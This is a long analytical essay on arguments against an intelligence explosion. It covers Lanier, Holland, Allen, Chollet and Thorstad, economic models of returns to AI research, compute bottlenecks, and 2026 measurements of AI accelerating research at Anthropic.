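Jaron Lanier, who now works at Microsoft Research, has opposed the singularity on two separate grounds. In 2000 he argued mainly that computers were getting exponentially faster but large programs were getting clumsier, so faster chips would not produce better minds. Since then he has written mostly about agency, arguing that technology does not create itself, that AI is a way of combining people's work, and that belief in the singularity resembles a religion. His claims about software can be checked against later events, but his claims about agency are harder to test and rule out less than they first seem to.

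### Clumsy programs on fast computers

Lanier illustrated the problem with his own laptops. Around 1990, a program took about an hour to index his files for searching. By 2000, he had a much faster computer with far more storage, but the indexing had to run overnight.

Part of the reason is mathematical. Making a problem twice as large often more than doubles the work, so extra speed buys less than one would expect. Suppose a computer becomes a million times faster. How much larger a problem it can solve in the same time depends on how the work grows:

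| Work grows in proportion to | Largest problem the faster computer can solve |
|---|---|
| *n*, the size of the problem | 1,000,000 times larger |
| *n*² | 1,000 times larger |
| *n*³ | 100 times larger |
| 2ⁿ | Larger by about 20 items |

Other causes are more practical. Disks had grown faster than the connections that carried data to and from them. Large programs contain old pieces written for different purposes that don't quite fit together, and programmers in a hurry rarely make things easier for whoever comes next. Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle, meaning that it "breaks before it bends". A single wrong character, for example, can stop a program from running.

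Lanier doubted the feedback loop in which computers design their own successors. Someone must first write the software that starts the process, and he saw no evidence that people could. Some of his colleagues hoped that a fast-changing part of a system would eventually transform the rest. He replied that in every known example, the parts that change quickly can't change very much. Germs, for example, soon become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls.

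Lanier was less certain than his tone suggests. He asked whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or because of something in the nature of software. A machine might write better programs than people do if the first explanation is right, but it will have the same trouble if the second is. He offered only what he called metaphorical support for the second explanation, and concluded that Moore's law would not outpace these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

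### Holland's doubts

Although his genetic algorithms are a way of making programs evolve, John Holland expressed similar doubts in April 2000, at the Stanford symposium on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The written record of his talk consists mainly of short accounts by people in the audience. Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines* quotes him as saying that "progress in software has not followed Moore's law", and reports that he expected machine intelligence eventually, but not by 2100. Craig Kaplan's notes, excerpted in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls* (2000), likewise record that he saw nothing close to a doubling every 18 months.

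Holland later estimated in Energy Daily's *Can Sentient Machines Evolve* (2003) that hardware performance doubled almost every year and a half, while software took at least 20 years to become twice as good. At that rate, hardware would become about 10,000 times faster in 20 years. He did not say how he measured software, so the figure is probably best read as an expert's impression.

His example at Stanford was the board game Go. Each of the 361 points on a Go board is empty, black or white, which allows 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Adding one row and one column would multiply that number by 3³⁹, about four billion billion. A computer that examined every arrangement would need 62 doublings in speed to finish the larger board in the same time, which would take more than ninety years at the pace of Moore's law.

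A genetic algorithm keeps the programs that score best on some test, so someone has to supply the test. In nature the test was survival, and intelligence was one of the traits that helped our ancestors pass it. Nobody knew what test would make programs evolve towards intelligence. Holland thought researchers needed a theory first, comparable to Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism. Mike Linksvayer's *Re: Hofstadter Symposium* (2000) reports that Holland compared machine intelligence to fusion power, which had made little progress in five decades despite billions in spending, because the theory was not good enough.

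Ray Kurzweil told the same audience that something like Moore's law did apply to software. Linksvayer was eager to hear why, but when Holland asked, Kurzweil mentioned only better development tools.

### Training instead of programming

Deep learning turned out to be a much better answer than development tools. Engineers write a fairly short program that defines a neural network and a way of scoring its output. The computer then adjusts the network's internal numbers, billions of them in a large model, to improve the score. The network gains new skills through training, so engineers don't have to write more code for each one. Faster chips let them train a larger network on more data, which usually makes it more capable. Lanier and Holland had doubted that faster computers would lead to more capable software in this way.

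In an early case, DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, in 2016. It looked at only a tiny fraction of possible positions, because its trained networks picked out the moves worth examining. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself, without any human games.

Nobody had found the theory Holland wanted, but he was right that someone had to find the test. Go has an obvious one, since a player either wins or loses. Predicting the next word of a text turned out to be a test that rewards a surprisingly wide range of abilities. His objection still applies to tasks such as writing essays, for which nobody has an automatic test.

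In his 2000 essay, Lanier imagined someone running a neural network on Linux, which he held in low regard, and waiting for Moore's law to make the network big enough to have an insight and rewrite its own operating system. He thought this was naive. AI developers now run their largest networks mostly on Linux, and the networks can write operating-system code. People had to invent better training methods to get there, and Lanier can fairly say that he had allowed for such unforeseen achievements. Still, his essay would have led readers to expect much less from bigger networks and faster chips than they delivered.

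Lanier did better at explaining what was wrong with ordinary software. His *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality of Cats and Apples* (2003) traced its brittleness to protocols, the exact codes that the parts of a program must share in advance. One error can be catastrophic. He wanted to build large systems whose parts would recognise patterns in one another and infer their meaning, making small errors constantly but seldom failing completely. Language models handle badly typed questions in much this way. Twenty years later he welcomed this flexibility in his New Yorker essay *There Is No A.I.*, which the blog reallyducksoup excerpted in *there is no ai* (2023). He looked forward to websites that would redesign themselves on the spot for a colour-blind visitor.

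Small errors add up over a long task. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Programming suffers less from this than one might expect because software is brittle. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, so the AI can notice the mistake and try again. The brittleness that Lanier complained about has also given developers an easy way to train AI to write software.

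### AI as a programmer

Anthropic said in a securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Engineers there increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line. So people have now written software that writes software, though Lanier saw no sign in 2000 that they could.

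But the 90% figure shows who wrote the code without showing how much the software improved. Compilers, the programs that translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, have written nearly all machine code for decades, and no intelligence explosion has followed. A 45-fold increase in code could also mean more of the bloat that Lanier described.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). A 180% increase would mean more than twice as much coding activity per release as before. Downloads did not rise to match. This seems consistent with Lanier's picture, in which most of the gain in programming is lost before it reaches users.

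He and colleagues found a more favourable result in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (July 2026), a study of 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm did not later reverse a larger share of them. This is some evidence against the idea that AI code is especially brittle. It isn't conclusive, because developers could have split their work into smaller changes to meet the target, and some faults take years to show.

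Neither study measures the software that matters most to the feedback loop, which is code that trains better models. An AI company can test that code by training a model with it, whether or not the public downloads more apps. The share of code that AI writes also doesn't show how much of the research it now leads. But Lanier's argument does suggest where the loop could stall. If people must review every change, and AI produces changes faster than people can read them, progress will depend on the reviewers until AI can review changes reliably too.

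### A collaboration of people

Lanier's later work focuses less on clumsy software than on the people whose work the software relies on. His favourite example is translation. Lanier (2014) recounts in *The Myth Of AI* that researchers spent three decades looking for a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries, and failed. In the 1990s, a group at IBM and others succeeded by matching phrases against a huge collection of existing human translations. Because slang and news change daily, the services have to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who don't know about it and aren't paid. Lanier rejects the comparison with makers of buggy whips, who were no longer needed once there were cars, because the system still needs the translators even as their incomes fall.

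Lanier applied the same idea to chatbots in 2023. "Big-model A.I. is made of people", he wrote, and he proposed making the systems less opaque by tracing each output to the people whose work contributed most to it. He calls this data dignity, and in some versions the contributors would be paid.

Lanier's view has not changed as the systems have improved. In *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*, Marie Boran (2026) reports that he compared a language model to Wikipedia on the StarTalk podcast in June 2026, except that the model's contributors are less visible and far less willing. A month earlier, he appeared on a podcast about paying people for new kinds of creative work that feed AI, described in Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*.

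This may be a good reason to pay translators, but it has little bearing on an intelligence explosion. Boran notes that adopting Lanier's description changes nothing technically. If a feedback loop could run in a system that people call an artificial mind, it could run in the same system when they call it a collaboration.

Lanier's stronger point is that if AI always needs fresh human work, it cannot improve much faster than people supply it. In 2014 he made a related point about recommendation engines. An engine that suggests films and then learns from what people watch is partly measuring the effect of its own suggestions. Without outside information, there is no way to tell whether its recommendations are any good. A machine that trained its successors only on its own output would have the same problem.

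But the outside information doesn't have to come from people. AlphaGo Zero got it from the rules of Go, and models that write programs or prove theorems can get it from automatic checks. Translation services may need people for as long as people keep inventing slang, but AI research needs them less because the result of an experiment on a computer doesn't depend on anyone's taste. Building the current systems required human work, but it doesn't follow that each later improvement will require a similar amount.

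### Possible or inevitable?

Lanier mainly criticises what he calls historical determinism, the belief that people are inevitably making computers that will surpass them and take over. In 2014 he argued that accelerating progress doesn't show that such computers are near. A traveller who is speeding up can't conclude that the destination is near without knowing how far away it is or what lies in between. Neuroscientists don't yet know how the brain represents most kinds of thoughts, so nobody knows how far AI has to go to match it.

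That is a good objection to reading the date of the singularity off a graph, and to Good's word "unquestionably". But it does not show that the loop can't run, and Lanier doesn't claim it does. He told UnHerd in 2023 that people could use the new technologies to destroy themselves. He thinks talk of an alien intelligence makes this harder to prevent, because it leaves people feeling they have fewer choices.

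Lanier goes further in a thought experiment about a cheap 3-D-printed drone that can kill people. He argues that it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI program sends the drones out, since the drones do the killing and society has to control them in any case. This argument works for a drone that already exists and a program of fixed ability, but a program that keeps getting better might invent weapons that nobody had thought of controlling. By treating the program as a minor detail, Lanier assumes that there will be no intelligence explosion, which is the point in dispute.

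So Lanier's view about agency can fit within the case for an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's version of that case already makes an exception for people deciding not to continue, and Lanier can be read as insisting that people really can make that choice.

### The comparison with religion

In Lanier's description, the singularity has a priesthood, an end of days, and a being that gains supreme power and is supposed to inspire awe. He compares translators who work unpaid "for the AI" to labourers whose rulers told them the pyramids were for a god, when in practice they served an elite. He has called the outlook "a new religion, expressed through an engineering culture". *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, published on The Frailest Thing, quotes that line and then points out that the historian David Noble had traced the religion of technology back about a thousand years. In *You Are Not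 a Gadget* (2010), Lanier compared the singularity with the Rapture, the event in which some Christians expect to be taken up to heaven. He was still making the argument in January 2026, on the Beauty at Work podcast.

The philosopher John Gray made a similar charge in 2011, comparing the singularity with old myths of a sudden event that transforms the world. Lanier had counted Daniel Dennett among the "cybernetic totalists" and wondered in 2000 whether he believed in the singularity too. Dennett did not, and wrote in 2015 that it had the marks of an urban legend, though he granted that it was possible in principle. He was more worried that people would hand over authority to machines that did not deserve it, which is close to Lanier's concern.

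One reply is that a motive for believing something does not make it false. Kepler studied the planets to find God's plan for the heavens. The same motive led him to claim first that the spacing of the orbits follows a nested set of geometrical solids, which is wrong, and later that the orbits are ellipses, which is right. Only observation could show which claim was right. Critics have motives too, and Lanier admits that his own refusal to extend empathy to computers rests ultimately on faith.

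Motives matter when the evidence is someone's word. If engineers would expect a singularity whether or not one was coming, their expectation is very weak evidence for it. Lanier also thinks people are poor judges of minds unlike their own, and he advises anyone who doubts this to visit a dog show. He says people may even adapt to a stupid program until it looks clever, as when Americans borrow money they don't need because they know that credit-scoring software will raise their scores for it. These are good reasons to be wary of a user's impression that a chatbot is brilliant, but not to doubt a proof that a computer has checked or a program that does what its users asked for.

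The believers' record of predictions is harder to defend. According to Lanier, in 2000 they expected the threshold in about 2020, and it did not come. Religious movements have survived many such disappointments by choosing a new date. But a prediction can be late without having failed if the predicted event is visibly getting closer, and by 2026 AI could do much that Lanier's opponents had predicted and he had doubted.

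### Holding models back

Recent decisions by AI companies, which would have been impossible if technology developed by itself, support Lanier's claim that people are in charge of it. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its Mythos model because it could break into computer systems, and gave it only to selected organisations (Dispatches, *AI and Its Discontents*). In September OpenAI shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

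But the delays were short. Anthropic put a model of the same class as Mythos on general sale in June, with added safeguards, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Each company has competitors, so one company's restraint may only change who goes first. When friends of Lanier circulated a petition for a collective pause in 2023, he found the idea too hazy because nobody had said what progress would allow the pause to end.

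Even if a company decides not to release a model, its researchers can still use it to help build the next one, and the feedback loop would run through that internal use. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If they did, customers would see slower progress while the work that could lead to an explosion continued inside the companies. To stop that work, people would have to decide not to use the models for research, or not to train them at all.

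## Paul Allen on whether each advance makes the next one harder

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn't Near* that research on intelligence slows as it progresses, because each advance in understanding the mind reveals more detail to explain, which makes the next advance harder. They called this the complexity brake. They expected it to delay a singularity for a very long time, but did not think it made one impossible.

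### The complexity brake

Technology Review published the article in October 2011 as a challenge to Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into steps, roughly these:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
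3. Understanding the brain in detail by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in neuroscience, and the complexity brake works against one.
4. Duplicating a brain takes much of the same understanding, because a scan does not show how the parts behave.
5. Creating an equivalent from scratch is subject to the same brake, and AI research in 2011 was nowhere near it.

Allen and Greaves contrasted the brain with computer memory, which consists of billions of identical transistors. They thought evolution had refined every neural circuit individually, so understanding one would not help much with the next. The economist Arnold Kling, in *The Complexity Brake*, suggests that the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics, where researchers make a lot of progress until complexity slows them down. One of Kling's readers objected that the world looked hopelessly complex before Newton simplified it. Allen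 and Greaves had allowed for this to some extent. In sentences collected in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe science as slow, grinding work with unpredictable flashes of insight, which they argued nobody can count on arriving by 2045.

AI Impacts complains that the article never measures progress in neuroscience or AI. Without a measurement, a reader who agrees that progress is slow still can't tell whether it will take 20 years or 200.

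The article is also mainly about people trying to build the first human-level AI. Its argument counts against Good's feedback loop only if the same brake would slow the machines after they took over the research.

### Kurzweil's reply

A week later Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had paraphrased the title of *The Singularity Is Near* but apparently hadn't read the book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces his more substantial points. Allen and Greaves had written that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that such "laws" work until they don't. Kurzweil compared it to thermodynamics, where the pressure of a gas is highly predictable even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. Similarly, he argued, the price of computing falls along a smooth curve even though individual research projects are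 unpredictable. He added that when engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, the pressure to find a replacement grew.

The comparison with gases is weak because physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the motion of its molecules, but nobody has derived exponential progress from the behaviour of research projects. Also, Kurzweil's curve describes hardware, while Allen and Greaves were mostly worried about software.

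His answer about the brain is better. The genome contains, by his estimate, only tens of millions of bytes of design information. That is too little to specify each circuit separately in a brain with about 100 trillion connections, so the design must repeat a great deal. This refutes the literal claim that evolution refined every circuit individually. But a short design can still be hard to understand, just as a few lines of code can produce behaviour that nobody can predict without running them.

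In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon (2011) raised the simpler objection that people can model and simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had written that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Cannon had brain scans in mind, and engineers trained neural networks instead, but the AI systems of 2026 show he was right that they didn't need that understanding first. Allen and Greaves's more general claim could still be true, because improving a trained network might also get harder with each improvement.

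### Chollet on the pace of science

François Chollet made that more general claim about all of science. In his 2017 essay against the intelligence explosion, he argued that scientific progress is linear, even though science builds on its own results and the effort behind it has grown exponentially. In an earlier essay, *The Singularity is not coming*, Chollet (2012) estimated that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century. Yet he thought that physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He argued that the first people in a field make the big, easy discoveries, and the growing number of scientists who follow only just makes up for the increasing difficulty.

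He tested the idea with a small simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each of which has a random impact and requires a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 points of effort each, and each picks the remaining discoveries that give the most impact within that limit. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

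Chollet took this as evidence that impact falls exponentially, but if impact kept falling at the rate of the first drop, the third researcher would achieve only about 120. The results are much closer to total impact growing with the square root of total effort, which would give the second and third researchers about 330 and 255.

The difference matters for his model of a self-improving AI, in which the impact of each discovery shrinks by a constant factor. As with the diminishing returns that worried Chalmers, the AI's knowledge approaches a fixed total and its progress slows toward zero. With a square root, knowledge has no fixed total until the pool of discoveries runs low. The AI would need ever more effort for each gain, but it would also be more able to supply it.

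Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute answered François Chollet's 2017 essay in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had claimed that self-improving systems never achieve exponential progress in practice, and Yudkowsky replied with a graph of world GDP. The graph shows that bottlenecks do not always stop growth, but it does not contradict Chollet's account of science, because the number of researchers and the amount of capital also grew exponentially.

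Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had advanced at a steady pace in recent decades. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to start from nothing. Machines that can copy what they have learned would not have to start from nothing, but the easy discoveries would still have been made already.

### Thorstad's fishing pond

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The fish near the surface are easily fooled and get caught first. The rest are deeper and shrewder, so a catch that once took minutes takes days. Because the difficulty comes from the fish that remain, a better angler faces it too, so Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not remove the problem.

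His examples come from several industries. Drug companies got more than forty new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by more than 60%, while the growth of crop yields slowed by 15%.

Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than computing power. Researchers have applied exponentially more compute to chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and the search for oil, and performance in each has improved only linearly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) objects that the usual measure for chess and Go, the Elo rating, is logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and one rated 800 points above should score about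 a hundred times as much. A steady rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This objection works well for board games, but it doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasting.

These are some of the five reasons Thorstad gives for doubting an explosion. The others include bottlenecks, physical limits and the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. He thinks supporters of the thesis have to show that rapid growth would last through many rounds of improvement, and that they have only pointed to short stretches of it. Chalmers's example of Turing, for instance, comes from the beginning of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. Thorstad does not say that an explosion is physically impossible.

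Thorstad warns that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many rounds. That is true, but if AI does the research, the number of researchers compounds too. The outcome depends on whether the number of researchers grows faster than their productivity falls.

### A model of the loop

Economists write the relationship like this:

growth rate of *A* = *c* · *R*^λ · *A*^(−β)

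*A* is the quality of AI software, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. A convenient measure of *A* is the amount of AI work the software gets out of a given number of chips. The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1, and lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is the strength of the complexity brake. If β is 0.5, for example, quadrupling *A* makes it grow half as fast for the same research effort.

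If *R* stays constant, growth slows forever, as Allen would expect. But if AI does all the research, *R* doubles whenever *A* doubles, because the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ−β). It rises over time if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are above 1. If *r* is below 1, growth slows even though the number of AI researchers keeps rising.

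The table takes λ as 1 and assumes that the first doubling of software quality takes 12 months.

| Time taken by | *r* = 2 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second doubling | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Tenth doubling | About two weeks | 12 months | 512 years |
| All ten doublings | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

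When *r* is 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the total never exceeds about 41 months, however many doublings there are. The formula gives infinite quality at that point, which is impossible, so growth must hit some real limit before then. Thorstad recalls a famous model of this kind from 1960 that projected an infinite world population by 2026. Population growth slowed long before that date.

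When *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so software quality rises by the same amount every year. This is the linear progress that Chollet described. If the first doubling takes a year, software quality would be eleven times its starting level after ten years. With an *r* of 1, it would be about a thousand times its starting level.

The technology writer Ramez Naam, whom Gwern quotes, gave a version of the brake that sounds more severe. If the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself (√2/2 ≈ 0.7). This assumes that the AI starts from scratch and has no more time than the team had. An AI that added to the existing design would follow the *r* = 0.5 column and keep improving, but its percentage growth rate would keep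 falling.

*r* determines whether growth speeds up, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.5 and β 0.25, *r* would still be 2, but each doubling would take 0.84 times as long as the one before, instead of 0.71 times.

A smooth formula also leaves out the time it takes to build each generation of AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that progress can become infinite only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. They do if each takes half as long as the last, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. But if they take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, the total time has no limit, and progress never becomes infinite, however large the gains are. The same is true if each generation needs some minimum time for training and tests, like the fixed delays in Hawkins's argument, though each generation could still bring a larger gain than the last.

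The model also simplifies by treating a better AI as a larger number of equal researchers. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, this implausibly implies that enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency alone might add more mediocre researchers without producing a good one. The simple model could also be too pessimistic, since it leaves out any gain from AI researchers becoming more intelligent.

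### What falling research productivity implies

The best-known evidence for the complexity brake is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They divided the rate of progress in various fields by the research effort behind it, and found that research productivity was falling in nearly all of them.

Thorstad uses Moore's law, one of their main examples, to argue against the intelligence explosion. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, so the industry needed 18 times as much research effort to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years.

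Yet these figures imply a high value of *r*. In those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. Each doubling of effort went with roughly five doublings of the result, so *r* was about 5. If better chips had automatically supplied proportionally more chip researchers, and nothing else had been scarce, progress would have sped up enormously despite the falling productivity. (Other things were scarce, of course, including factories that cost billions of dollars.)

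The same economists' results for the whole economy suggest the opposite. They calculated that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. At 2% growth a year, income per person doubles in about 35 years. Each doubling of effort therefore produces about 0.4 of a doubling in income per person, so *r* is about 0.4.

Research productivity fell in both cases, but *r* is far above 1 in one and well below 1 in the other. So a feedback loop could still speed up even if ideas are getting harder to find. Allen and Thorstad need the stronger claim that the difficulty of finding new ideas about AI grows faster than the number of researchers AI can supply.

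Yudkowsky had put the question in similar terms in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a paper on the returns to investing intelligence in producing more intelligence. He drew part of his evidence from human evolution. Brains use a great deal of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them unless the benefits outweighed the extra energy used. As he summarised it in the MIRI reply, he inferred from the growth of our ancestors' brains over the last few million years that the marginal returns to brain size had been increasing.

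This is some evidence against a brake that starts just above chimpanzee level. It is much weaker evidence about *r*, because evolution did not use the larger brains to design still larger ones, and because the returns to a larger brain differ from the returns to more research.

### Estimates for AI software

Researchers have tried to estimate *r* for software directly, since figures for chips or the US economy may not apply to AI software. They compare how fast programs have become more efficient with how fast the number of people working on them has grown. In 2024, Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated *r* at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, and about 1.4 for computer vision, both with wide margins of error.

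In 2025, Forethought, an Oxford research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applied such figures to the intelligence explosion. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued that *r* for AI software was probably somewhat above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten.

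The range is wide enough to include both Allen's view and Good's. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, an *r* of 0.4 makes each doubling take nearly three times as long as the last. With an *r* of 3.6, the formula reaches infinity in about two and a half years. At the central estimate of 1.2, ten doublings take a little over six years, instead of ten at a constant pace, which is fast but hardly the sudden explosion people usually imagine.

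The value of *r* can also fall as easy improvements run out. An *r* of 1.2 could drop below 1 after a few doublings, and the loop would then slow down. All these estimates come from work done by people and predate the laboratories' 2026 figures on AI-led research.

### When compute runs short

Progress might not speed up even if *r* seems to be above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that research depends on compute for running experiments and on data for training, and that a shortage of either could slow it down. Better software can supply more AI researchers, but it cannot make more chips for their experiments.

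Historical estimates of *r* are hard to interpret because research compute has grown along with the number of researchers. Suppose software quality doubled six times while the number of researchers doubled four times, which gives an *r* of 1.5. If research compute doubled eight times over the same period, and the two inputs contributed equally, total research input doubled six times and *r* is only 1. If compute then stops growing, each doubling of researchers raises total input by half a doubling, so the effective *r* is 0.5 and the loop slows down.

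That example assumes that extra researchers can partly make up for missing compute. How far they can is probably the most important unknown in this dispute. Economists measure it by the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, enough researchers can keep research accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If it is below 1, the chips set a maximum speed for research, however many researchers there are.

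Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this elasticity in a 2025 paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the companies' mix of researchers and compute changed as the relative costs of the two changed. Their first model gave an elasticity of about 2.6, so researchers could replace compute quite easily. In their second model, they assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the newest AI systems. Those systems had grown so much that a company's additional compute allowed far fewer additional experiments than it first seems. This model gave an elasticity close to zero, so researchers could hardly replace compute.

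The paper had data from only four companies, too few to show which model was right. The answer depends on whether small experiments show what will work in large systems. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues gave some reason to doubt that they do. Most of the gains in training efficiency that they could account for between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help more at larger scales, above all the switch to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. A laboratory that ran only small experiments would have underestimated these changes.

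On the other hand, more efficient software lets a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If it halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, it can run twice as many experiments at that level. Better researchers could also choose their experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, and stop hopeless runs early. These savings would be large if today's laboratories waste a lot of compute, and they would shrink as the waste disappeared.

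Yudkowsky did think compute mattered. In the MIRI reply, he guessed that making AI researchers' brains a thousand times faster might speed up progress by a factor of only 50, because they would have to make do with smaller and quicker experiments. He guessed that making computers a thousand times faster, with researchers still at human speed, would speed it up by a factor of at most 5. In the growth model, the factor of 50 corresponds to a λ of about 0.57, so progress would accelerate if β were below that. These were guesses about people in 2017, when experiments were far cheaper than they are now.

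More money could also relieve a shortage of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a loop in which higher output pays for more chips and data, which keep the research going. This loop could continue even where better software alone would stall, but it would be slower, because chip factories and power stations take years to build.

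## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

The existing estimates of *r* come from research that people did, so they can only suggest what will happen when AI does it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research, and an outside group spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the effect. All three found that AI is speeding up the work, but their findings leave a lot of room for disagreement about how much, and about whether the speed-up can lead to further speed-ups.

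### METR's study of Anthropic

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley that assesses what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff held about fifteen interviews at Anthropic and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

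Most of the public evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI publishes. No single test can track AI for years, because early models fail nearly all of a hard test and later models pass nearly all of an easy one. The index therefore uses item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare pupils who sat different exams. It estimates the difficulty of every test and the ability of every model together, from the available results. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

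Analysts look for acceleration by plotting the scores against time and fitting two straight lines that meet at a bend. METR found the line after October 2025 was 1.9 times as steep as the line before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

In a guest essay on the blog Noahpinion, Ramez Naam cites Epoch's rule of thumb that each five-point rise in the public index corresponds to a doubling in the length of tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take a person. By that rule, if the index rose by 10 points a year, AI could handle tasks four times as long each year. At nearly double that rate, 19 points a year, the tasks would become about fourteen times as long each year.

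The estimate depends heavily on how METR does the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across the alternatives METR tried, and only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. Anthropic is also running out of tests that its models don't already pass. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* points out that Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, down from 25.

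The result also depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Zvi Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, with only the public models, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace.

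A jump of this size has happened before. Epoch AI found that the best score on the public index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time developers began training reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI did very little AI research in 2024, so the episode shows that progress can almost double in speed without a feedback loop. METR has not simply measured the same jump, because its baseline begins in March 2024.

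### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, for example, it would have risen by only 20% without AI.

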